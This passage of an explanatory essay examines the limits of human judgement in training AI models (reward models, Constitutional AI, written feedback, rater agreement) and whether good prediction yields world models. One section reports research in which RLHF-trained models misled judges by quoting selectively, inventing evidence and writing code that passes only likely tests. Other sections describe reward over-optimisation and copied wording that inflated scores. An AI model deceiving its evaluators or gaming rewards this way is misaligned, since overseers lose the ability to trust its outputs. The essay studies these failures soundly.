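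Their larger reward model beat eight conventional ones on a test of choosing the correct answer despite misleading style, though it trailed seven of them on a more general test. A few bad labels also made a large difference. Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a request, and the researchers corrected the labels in 572 such cases. The corrections raised the rate at which their smaller reward model favoured justified refusals from 29 to 90 percent. Complaints may be even less reliable as a guide to understanding, because someone who asks for an explanation often can't tell whether it is right.

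### Sixteen principles in place of labels

People can extend their judgement by writing down principles for a model to apply. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used this method to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They chose their 16 principles fairly informally.

A model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised each answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it. The researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers. The new model wrote pairs of answers to similar prompts, and another model chose the less harmful of each pair, again following a random principle. The researchers trained the reward model on the resulting 182,831 comparisons and on 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people still supplied much of the data.

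Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, at the same level of helpfulness. The human raters had rewarded evasive answers, so models trained on their labels learned to avoid sensitive questions. The new assistant usually explained its objections instead. When the researchers trained it for too long, however, it added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to provocative prompts. Rewording the principles seemed to help with overly harsh answers, and it takes much less time than collecting tens of thousands of new labels.

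Sixteen sentences can replace so many labels only because the model already knows a great deal. One principle tells the model to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. It doesn't define wisdom, so the model has to rely on what it has learned from text and earlier training. A principle for understanding might tell the model to choose the explanation that would better prepare a pupil for an unfamiliar question. That would save a lot of human work if the model could already judge this, but otherwise the model would produce many bad labels.

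### Feedback in words

When a person picks the better of two answers, the choice supplies at most one bit of information, even if the person spent ten minutes on it. Explaining what was wrong could give the model much more information. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges training methods by how much of such an explanation they keep, from the full critique to a single number.

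Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, give an example of how information is lost when feedback is reduced to a number. One reviewer might call an answer redundant but correct, and another might call a different answer compact but full of typos. Both comments could be converted to a score of 0.8.

Their method trains a model on reviewers' comments instead of scores. The model answers a problem, a reviewer comments on the answer, and the model then learns to reproduce that answer when given the problem and the comment. This teaches it what kind of answer gets each kind of comment. To get a good answer, a user puts a glowing comment before the problem, just as someone might ask a model trained on chess records to continue a game between grandmasters. On one set of mathematics problems, the model scored 68.5 percent with a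 glowing comment and 17.1 percent with a damning one.

The researchers then ran further rounds in which the model aimed for favourable comments and received new ones. It averaged 38.7 percent on five sets of mathematics problems, against 38.4 percent for a model trained with GRPO on the same reviewer's numerical scores. Training on comments therefore worked about as well as training on scores, which is slightly disappointing because comments contain much more information. The experiment also saved no human labelling, because an AI model wrote all the comments.

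Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured how much expert time written feedback might save. They trained one small model to write short stories and another to plan AI safety experiments. An expert scored some of the outputs and wrote a detailed review of each. A weaker model, acting as the reward model, learned from these reviews and scored the rest. At intervals the expert reviewed new outputs and the researchers updated the reward model.

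For comparison, they trained each small model directly on the expert's scores, using up to about 100,000 reviews. The table shows how much of the improvement from this training the cheaper methods achieved.

| Task | How the reward model used the reviews | Share of the improvement | Reduction in expert reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | Added to its instructions | up to 35 percent | 50 times fewer |
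| Short stories | Retrained on them | about 80 percent | up to 20 times fewer |
| Short stories | Retrained on them | 100 percent | 3 times fewer |
| Experiment plans | Added to its instructions | up to 35 percent | 30 times fewer |
| Experiment plans | Retrained on them | 100 percent | 10 times fewer |

Retraining worked much better than adding reviews to the instructions. For experiment plans, the added reviews seem not to have helped, because a reward model with no expert reviews achieved 39 percent of the improvement. For stories, a reward model without them achieved only 8 percent.

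To test whether the written comments mattered, Ye and Benton trained another reward model on the same number of story reviews but kept only the scores. It became unreliable within 200 training steps after every update, while reward models trained on the full reviews stayed reliable much longer. A version trained on the comments without the scores did as well as one trained on both. Choosing which outputs to review made no difference, so the benefit of carefully chosen comparisons may not carry over to written feedback.

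These savings would weaken premise 4 considerably if they held for human experts. At ten minutes a review, 100,000 reviews would take an expert about nine working years, and a tenth as many would take less than one. But the expert in both tasks was a stronger language model, so the experiments did not save any human labels either. Human experts might write less, or disagree more about what makes a good story. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

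### Judging answers unlike the labelled ones

All these methods assume that the learned judge stays accurate on outputs that differ from the ones people labelled. Some evidence supports this when the difference is modest. The judgements of Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model, trained on Reddit summaries, matched people's judgements of news summaries 66.5 percent of the time, almost as often as people agreed with one another. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of new labellers with 69.6 percent accuracy, nearly as high as the 72.4 percent for the labellers whose choices they were trained on.

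Training against a reward model is a harder test of it, because training shifts the outputs toward whatever scores highest. Suppose one explanation in every thousand is bad but gets the reward model's top score. Someone who checks a hundred scores will probably find nothing wrong. But a training run with five million attempts would produce about 5,000 of these explanations and make each of them more likely. As they became more common, the reward model's error rate would rise, even though the model had not changed.

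Christiano and colleagues saw something like this when they collected all their labels at the start of training. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies. Stiennon and colleagues tried to limit the problem by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

reward = reward model's score − *β* × log(new probability ÷ original probability)

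The two probabilities are the one the model now assigns to its summary and the one it assigned before reinforcement learning began. *β* sets the size of the penalty. If training has made a summary eight times as likely, the penalty is about 2.1*β*. The penalty keeps the model's writing close to the kind that people judged. When the penalty was weak enough, summaries eventually got worse as their scores rose.

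The penalty could hinder training for understanding, because the best explanations may be quite unlike any the model wrote before. The alternative is to keep asking people to judge new outputs during training, as Christiano and colleagues recommend. The number of judgements needed then depends on how far training moves the model from its starting point, and people have to judge explanations that may be increasingly unfamiliar to them too.

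## How much judgement people can supply, and how good it is

Long before anyone trained language models on human preferences, programmers used human judgement in interactive evolution, in which a program produces variations, a person picks the good ones, and the program breeds the next generation from those. Picbreeder did this with pictures. John Biles, a computer scientist and jazz trumpeter at the Rochester Institute of Technology, started doing it with jazz in the early 1990s and soon found that one listener can supply little judgement.

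### GenJam and the fitness bottleneck

Biles's program, GenJam, improvises solos over a synthesised rhythm section. According to *Life with GenJam*, it keeps 64 one-bar melodies and 48 phrases, each made up of four of those bars. A listener types "g" for good or "b" for bad, and each keystroke raises or lowers the scores of the current bar and phrase by one point. GenJam allows for the listener's reaction time. To breed, it draws four bars or phrases at random, makes two new ones from the two with the highest scores, and discards the other two. Each generation replaces half of the collection.

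Evolution can run unattended for thousands of generations if a program can work out which of two candidates is better. GenJam depends on a person listening, a limit that Biles and Eign, in *GenJam Populi*, called the "fitness bottleneck" (fitness is the evolutionary term for a candidate's score). At 160 beats a minute, playing all 48 phrases once takes nearly five minutes, so a thousand generations would take 80 hours of continuous listening. A Picbreeder user could take in 15 pictures at a glance, but a listener has to hear solos one at a time. When Biles set up a booth at a one-day technology fair, a series of passers-by got through about 15 generations.

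Listening this closely is also hard work. Even professional music teachers struggled to give opinions continuously while the music played. People who knew nothing about jazz, music or computers rarely lasted more than one tune, because they couldn't form opinions about what they heard. Of the listeners who kept going, some tapped a key on every beat and others once in several bars. According to Biles, selection still worked as long as the better phrases ended up with higher scores.

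Biles also used whole audiences as judges. He gave people cards that were green on one side and red on the other, watched which colour more of them showed, and typed the letters himself. This probably made the verdicts more reliable, but everyone heard the same solo, so the audience judged no more music than one person would have.

Biles, Anderson and Loggi (1996), in *Neural network fitness functions for a musical IGA*, tried to ease the bottleneck of human listening. They trained a neural network on bars and phrases that people had already scored, hoping that it could take over some of the scoring. This is essentially the plan behind a reward model, and in their case it failed. In the 2004 tutorial *Evolutionary Music*, Biles gave three general reasons why neural networks seldom work as music critics: they rarely generalise beyond their examples, the features they receive miss the essence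 of the music, and they ignore context. Context matters because a good phrase becomes tiresome when it keeps coming back, a problem Biles called "The lick that ate my solo".

Today's reward models have a large advantage over the 1996 network because they start as language models already trained on a huge amount of text. Networks that judge music have improved too. *Using Recurrent Neural Networks to Judge Fitness in Musical Genetic Algorithms* (2017) reports that networks with a form of memory could take the listener's place in a program based on GenJam, though they still did poorly in many respects. But Biles's three reasons also apply to explanations. Whether an explanation is good depends on what the pupil already knows and has just been told.

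Biles eventually got round the bottleneck by improving what GenJam produced before anyone judged it. In 1994 he let it breed for dozens of generations without feedback, and the solos hardly improved. He repeated the trial five years later, after giving GenJam better starting material and more musical ways of altering a phrase. The solos now sounded decent without any feedback, although they lacked the "really nice moments" of a well-trained soloist. By 2002 he had dropped explicit scoring altogether (Biles, 2002, *GenJam in Transition*). A later version started from phrases in a published collection of jazz licks, so it still relied on human judgement, which musicians had exercised long before.

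A language model trained on text starts from a similar position. It can already produce decent explanations, so human judges don't have to guide it there from random output. The judges may still be needed for the equivalent of the really nice moments.

### Paying a crowd

Another way to deal with fatigue is to hire more people. Lehman and Miikkulainen, in *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets*, bought judgements through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. They paid five cents for rating nine pictures, and 726 people completed 2,300 of these tasks, for a total of $115 before fees. Fatigue was hardly an issue, since most of the people who rated pictures in the main experiments did only one task.

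The pictures improved over ten generations, and the results were better when a program had first picked out some interesting starting pictures. Five people rated each set. Averaging their ratings worked badly because the most interesting pictures divided people, so the average favoured pictures that everyone found tolerable. Counting how many people put a picture first worked better. An unusual explanation might well divide expert judges in the same way, and a reward model that fits one score to everybody's choices would then tend to score a safe explanation higher.

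Lehman and Miikkulainen point out that human judgement, unlike computing, doesn't get cheaper as chips improve. They were also buying opinions that almost anyone can give, and an opinion on whether a proof is sound costs more than five cents.

### A million answers at five minutes each

If an expert needs five minutes to judge whether an answer shows understanding, judging a million answers would take about 83,000 hours, or some 42 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. In training, AlphaZero played and scored chess games at a rate of a million every 12 minutes.

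A million attempts is a realistic number for a training run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 5.3 million. Even for a research experiment with small models, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, generated 600,000 answers and up to 300,000 comparisons between them. They used a model with 70 billion weights, instead of people, to judge the comparisons.

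The money needed for human judgement is less daunting than the years of work. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people up to three minutes to judge an answer to a reading question, and paid $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. Students who judged computer programs had ten minutes for each and could earn up to $9 per program. Someone who used all the time and was always right would have earned $54 to $60 an hour. At $60 an hour and five minutes each, judging a million answers costs $5 million, which a large AI company can afford. A thousand people could finish the work in about two weeks.

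Premise 4 therefore looks too strong for school physics, because a company could hire a thousand people who know the subject. It is much more plausible for specialised subjects. If only fifty people in the world can judge the answers, each would have to spend almost 1,700 hours on them, and they presumably have their own research to do. They might also have to repeat the work for the next model, if its answers differ enough.

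A person's comparison of two answers supplies at most one bit of information, so a million comparisons supply at most 125 kilobytes. An automatic pass-or-fail check also supplies at most one bit, but it costs almost nothing. An expert who is paid $60 an hour and reads each answer for five minutes costs $10 per comparison.

### How often judges agree

When judges disagree, each comparison between two answers provides less than one bit of information. In the InstructGPT study, two hired raters who compared the same answers made the same choice only about 73 percent of the time, according to Naru News' *What is a reward model in AI?*.

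If one answer is always truly better and the raters' mistakes are independent, we can work out how accurate they are from how often they agree. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 84 percent of the time, they agree in 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73 percent, of cases. A verdict that is right 84 percent of the time carries a little over a third of a bit of information, so the bit that seemed to cost $10 costs nearly $30.

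Random mistakes like these are fairly harmless because they average out over many judgements, though collecting that many is expensive. More judgements don't remove a mistake that all the raters share. If every rater is impressed by long answers, the raters will agree with one another even when they are wrong.

Wen and colleagues' programming task provides a rough way to tell which kind is more common, because thorough tests had already settled whether each program was correct. The raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with the truth and 0.63 with one another, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. If the truth were the only thing the verdicts had in common, their correlation with one another would be about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. It was far higher, so the raters must have been making many of the same mistakes. One likely reason is that they checked programs in the same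 way, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests for each and not trying large or complicated inputs.

High agreement among experts is therefore poor evidence that they are right, particularly at the frontier of a subject. Wen and colleagues could pay people more for correct judgements, and measure how often they were wrong, only because somebody already knew the answers. When a model proposes an explanation for something no one has explained, there is no answer key to check the experts against. They can look for errors in the reasoning and work out what the explanation predicts, but that may take weeks, and they may share the assumption that has kept the whole field from solving the problem. Until an experiment or a proof settles the question, even the people who know the most are somewhat like GenJam's visitors who had never listened to jazz.

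### When training misleads the judges

Wen and colleagues studied what happens to human judges when a model is trained to win their approval. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

They trained small models with ordinary RLHF methods. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one based on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and one based on judgements of arguments about these passages. The programming task had too little human data for a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, to imitate the checks their raters had made. None of the rewards was designed to encourage deception. People then judged answers from before and after training, without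 knowing which were which.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate before training | Judges' error rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8 percent | 48.2 percent |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9 percent | 58.5 percent |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3 percent | 45.7 percent |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training in any of the three cases. People approved of them more often because the wrong answers had become more convincing. With the second reward, people accepted 41 percent of wrong answers before training and 65 percent afterwards. Random guessing would have given an error rate of 50 percent on the reading task, so these judges did worse than chance.

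On the reading task, the trained models had learned to quote selectively, invent evidence, and give arguments that were internally consistent but false. Their programs passed the tests that judges were likely to write but failed others. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

These results come from long-outdated models with about seven billion weights. The judges also had only three minutes to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, which takes most people more than ten. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers to the reading questions, so careful people with enough time could judge these answers well. The programming reward was also easy to exploit.

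Still, the result counts against solving the bottleneck by having people judge faster. Slower labels might not be enough either, because the second reward model learned from people with no time limit, and the judges' error rate rose most with that model. When training a model to understand, the main worry is an explanation that makes readers feel they have understood when they haven't. A judge who asks a follow-up question is harder to fool than one who only reads, but takes longer.

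### Chasing the reward model's score

Wen and colleagues studied the gap between what people approve of and what is correct. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how training widens a second gap, between what people approve of and what the reward model predicts they will approve of.

Measuring this with people would have taken a very large number of judgements, so the researchers replaced the human judges with a reward model with six billion weights, called the gold model, and treated its score as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on these comparisons, as others train reward models on human choices. They then trained language models to score highly with a proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

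Both scores rose at first, but then the gold score levelled off and fell while the proxy's score kept rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation, which is a form of reward hacking.

Gao and colleagues found simple formulas for the gold score. They depend on how far the language model has moved from where it started. To measure this, take the logarithm of (new probability ÷ original probability), the quantity in Stiennon and colleagues' penalty, and average it over the new model's answers. This average is known as the KL divergence. If *d* is its square root, then for reinforcement learning

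true gain = *d* × (*α* − *β* log *d*)

and for a simpler method called best-of-*n*, in which the model writes *n* answers and keeps the one the proxy likes best,

true gain = *d* × (*α* − *β d*)

Here *α* reflects how quickly quality improves at the start, and *β* reflects how quickly the proxy's errors offset that improvement. Both depend on the proxy's size and on how many comparisons it was trained on.

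The second formula is easy to try out. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, using natural logarithms. With the invented values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the gains are:

| Answers to choose from | *d* | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 150 answers gives the best result. Choosing from 60,000 is hardly better than choosing from four, because the winner is then often an answer whose proxy score is far too high. Gao and colleagues worked out their formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

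Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the sum of true quality and random noise, which follow bell curves of equal width. Then, on average, half of any gain in the proxy's score is a real gain in quality, so quality keeps rising however far selection goes. A fall requires a worse kind of error, such as a type of bad answer that reliably gets a high score.

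Gao and colleagues also found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but going through the same ones four times didn't help at all. Larger proxies also did better. Stiennon and colleagues' penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

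The gold model was an imperfect copy of human taste, so the experiment did not test whether the original judges were right. In real training, a model can exploit both the differences between the proxy and the judges and the judges' mistakes.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation in methods that train directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model, and finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes work by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slowed over-optimisation, but each round helped less than the one before.

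Quality doesn't always rise and then fall, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same amount to every score. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks answers perfectly, so choosing by it does no harm. The paper also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, who found that quality can rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on where the proxy's errors lie.

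The same paper describes a 2026 experiment by Wahi that is close to the problem of understanding. One change to a system's instructions raised the match between its stated reasons and the expected ones from 23 to 80 percent. The change did this by copying the wording of the expected reasons, and the system got no better at identifying defects correctly. Anyone judging the system by its explanations would have wrongly thought it had improved a lot.

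### Whether a few judgements could be enough

This arithmetic matters much less if people need to judge only a small sample. A robot learned backflips from about 900 comparisons, and Ye and Benton reduced the number of expert reviews needed, which is some evidence that a sample can be enough.

Choosing what to show people can also save effort. In *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, Quiroz, Louis and colleagues kept a population of 100 candidates but showed the user only a few, once every few generations. The user picked the best, or the best and the worst, and the program scored the others by their similarity to those picks. This needed about a tenth as many evaluations as the usual method.

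The users in this experiment were simulated, and the task was to evolve a string of 100 zeros and ones with as many ones as possible. Similarity is a very good guide to quality in this task, because a string that differs from a good one in a single place is nearly as good. But changing one word can make a correct explanation wrong, as when "air slows a feather more than a stone" becomes "air slows a feather less than a stone". A learned judge of explanations therefore has to distinguish the differences that matter from those that don't, which already takes some understanding of the subject.

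Aouad and colleagues' results are the most direct evidence on how much each extra judgement adds. They found that the true gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log *M* and *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that training is allowed to reach. This fitted their experiments closely with proxies of three sizes. The reason is easiest to see in a simpler problem. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of ten is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above average, the best of a thousand about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9. Each further step up takes a much larger number of candidates, and somebody has to judge them.

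By this formula, a thousand comparisons give about 71 percent of the gain from a million, which strongly supports the view that a small sample is enough. But the formula also implies that improving a model through extra judgements soon becomes very expensive. Training a model twice as far, as measured by *K*, is worthwhile only if the trainer squares the number of comparisons, from a thousand to a million, and the gain then rises by only 41 percent. If real understanding lies far from what the model already tends to write, a few judgements won't be enough to reach it, and even a million may not be.

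The theory behind the formula assumes that people choose the pairs to compare in advance, without knowing which answers are promising, and that judging one answer reveals nothing about the quality of any other. Supporters of small samples rely most on these assumptions being wrong, and they are wrong when an expert hunts for a model's misconceptions. For example, one question about whether 30,031 is prime can expose a mistake that would spoil thousands of answers. This is a good reason to think that well-chosen judgements could beat the formula, but nobody has shown by how much.

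Settling this would take an experiment with human experts, because Gao and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues, and Ye and Benton all used models as their judges. Researchers could train copies of a model to explain a subject such as mechanics, each using a reward model based on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 expert judgements. For the set of 1,000, experts would choose which answers to examine and ask follow-up questions. A separate panel that took no part in the training would test each copy on new what-if questions at regular intervals, with no time limit. Ten thousand half-hour tests at $60 an hour would cost $300,000.

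If the copy trained on 1,000 well-chosen judgements did as well as the others, and its results with the panel kept improving as training continued, premise 4 would be much weaker for that subject. If its results peaked early and fell while its reward kept rising, and only a steady supply of new judgements could prevent this, the bottleneck would be real. The researchers would need to repeat the test on a subject where the experts are unsure, since success in mechanics might depend on having judges who already know the answers.

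## Whether good prediction produces an accurate model of the subject

The detective-story argument holds that a system can predict a subject well only by learning how it works. If that is true, human judges would matter much less. Researchers test the claim by training a network on records of a small world whose rules they know, such as a board game or a street grid. They then check whether the network has formed a "world model", an internal representation of that world's parts and how they affect one another.

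### Reading a board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between two of the player's own, and trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show what the board looks like.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves, each written as a list of square names. The model received no rules, no board and no information about which squares are adjacent, such as B4 and C4. In new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because a model trained only on games that began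 with three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02 percent.

The researchers trained probes to look for a board inside the model. A probe is a small separate network that takes the model's internal activity and predicts whether each square is empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong on about 1.7 percent of squares, compared with about 25 percent for the same kind of probe attached to an untrained copy of the model. But a capable probe may do some of the computation itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the probe, rather than the model, may have computed the board.

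The researchers' second test is therefore more convincing. To see what the model would predict if the board were different, they stopped it mid-game, altered its activity until the probe's output showed that one square had changed, and let it continue. If the model was using this internal board to choose moves, its predictions should now be legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, the original predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors when judged against the altered board, and the edits cut this to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

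Simpler "linear" probes, which can only add up weighted activity, still got 20 percent of squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model was recording discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, so one rule could cover both players' moves. Linear probes could read the board in this form, and edits based on them changed the model's moves as before. This largely answers the worry that the probe was working out the board itself instead of reading it from the model.

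Later studies mostly agree. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that researchers have found linear representations of the board even in models with a single layer, and clearer ones in deeper models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found further support for the hypothesis. However, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites an analysis that found Othello-GPT's board model to be fragmented into many rules of thumb. The board model is still accurate, but its fragmentation resembles the fractured representations that Kumar and colleagues found in picture networks.

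### Directions without a map

A high rate of legal moves can be poor evidence of a world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in over 99 percent of positions, though it has no information about the board.

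The researchers looked for a better test using taxi rides in Manhattan. They represented the street map as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north, north-west, east". One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with the street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks through the city.

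All three models produced valid routes for at least 96 percent of new trips, and 97 percent of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. The researchers then compared pairs of routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. A model with a correct map should allow the same continuations after both routes. The compression score in the table measures how well the models did this, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers also forced random detours by replacing some of the models' turns with other legal ones.

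| Training routes | Compression score | Valid trips, no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | Detours at 10% | Detours at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The drop from 99 to 69 percent suggests that the model failed on nearly every trip with even one detour. The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 turns. If each turn has a 1 percent chance of becoming a detour, about 68 percent (0.99³⁸) of trips of that length will have no detours, which is close to the 69 percent that the model completed.

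Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by each model's routes. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. They then added random mistakes to correct routes, at the same rate as the model made them. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional mistakes could not explain the errors in the model's map.

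### Why the two results can both be right

Suppose a taxi in a plain grid has to go ten blocks north and three east, and roadworks force it one block west. A driver with a map knows it now has to go four blocks east. But in a set of shortest routes, no taxi with that destination goes west at that point, so a model can achieve a very low prediction loss on those routes without learning how to recover. Random walks include many wrong turns, so a model trained on them has to keep track of where the taxi is.

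Othello shows the same pattern. When Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to Li and colleagues' models, the model trained on random games did well and played almost perfectly after detours. A second model, trained on games from human championships, usually failed to treat two openings that led to the same board as equivalent, and it broke down immediately after detours. Championship players avoid most legal positions, and there were far fewer of their games, so both variety and quantity may have mattered. In the taxi study, quantity alone doesn't explain the difference. The model trained on altered street lengths was much larger than the shortest-route model and was trained on about ten times as many routes, but it coped no better with detours.

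The random-walk taxi model had a better map than its routes suggested. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reports that the taxi's current intersection could be identified from the model's internal activity with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. The researchers then edited that activity to move the taxi to a different intersection, one turn from its destination. For 94 percent of the intersections they tested, the model's next turn was correct for the new position in more than half of the trials. The evidence for streets was weaker. When the researchers activated an intersection and gave the model a turn, the correct next intersection responded most strongly for 77 percent of streets.

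But the model sometimes lost track of its position on this map. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity, and when the signal for the true position weakens, a similar pattern can replace it. This happened most when the taxi had made at least 60 turns and was still at least 20 turns from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1 percent of the training data but 5.4 percent of one test.

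Beckmann and colleagues then strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every turn. In a harsh test that often forced the model to take the legal turn it rated lowest, its success rate rose from 63 to 72 percent, and its compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Losing track of its location therefore explains part of the failure, but the model still failed on more than a quarter of detour trips with the strengthened signal. The two models trained on shortest routes performed far worse, and the researchers could reliably identify only 13 and 17 percent of the intersections from their internal activity, so the original verdict still seems right for those models.

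### Planets without gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force:

force = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ ÷ *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the sun and planet, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that could predict orbits as Kepler did would also acquire Newton's law. They trained a model with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its forecasts were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² measures fit, and 1 is perfect).

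The researchers tested for a world model by briefly training the network on a new task and seeing how it generalised. If its internal representation was organised around positions, speeds and masses, it should need only a few examples to learn something that depends on them. They trained it on the true force at 1 percent of the points on our own solar system's orbits, and it predicted the force at the remaining points poorly.

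In a larger version, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's predicted forces. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m₁)). When the program instead fitted forces predicted by a simple method that had the true positions, speeds and masses, it found Newton's law every time.

The first test is better evidence than the strange formulas that have attracted attention. In the test that produced the formulas, the network could hardly work out a planet's mass from its orbit, because a light planet and a heavy one follow practically the same path. The method it was compared with was given the masses. To try to compensate, the training included two force readings from each test system. The first test scaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of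 the planet's mass, and the network still did badly.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found one likely cause in how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. At the start of training, the network therefore represented neighbouring bins as no more alike than distant ones, and it never learned their order accurately enough to calculate distances well.

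Liu and colleagues represented the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, a probe could recover the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force only roughly, with an R² of about 0.9. With two, the result reversed, and the R² for force rose to 0.999. In their setup the sun always had the same mass, which made the force easier to work out than in the original study.

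The network with 100 positions also made better forecasts, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. This is a problem for the view that better prediction leads to deeper understanding, because the researchers had to withhold information that would have improved the network's predictions in order to get it to represent force. Fitting an ellipse still reflects a real understanding of how planets move, and the ellipse can be used to answer some what-if questions, such as where the planet will be in a year. But it can't be used to predict what would happen if the sun suddenly lost half its mass, since the planet would no longer follow that ellipse.

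The same kind of test on Othello gave mixed results. Vafa and colleagues took networks that could already predict legal moves and trained them to output the whole board. The boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves, so the networks seem to have recovered "enough of" the board for their original task. Learning to predict moves first still helped a transformer identify which player had more discs. After training on that task, it was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for a transformer trained from scratch.

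### Larger models, more varied data and different objectives

Scale has not reliably fixed these problems. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, a much narrower random-walk model completed 78 percent of the harsh detour trips, compared with 63 percent for the large one. In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues settled the answer. But when two sets of clues meant the same thing, it often allowed different further clues after each, so it scored only 0.21 on compression.

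The evidence on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, is more limited. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other times were poor. The models could presumably recite Newton's law, so they may have failed to recognise that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems.

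*The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six newer models on open-ended what-if questions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but all six were far from perfect, particularly when they had to follow consequences through several interacting causes. Stronger models have appeared since, and nobody seems to have repeated the taxi or orbit tests on them.

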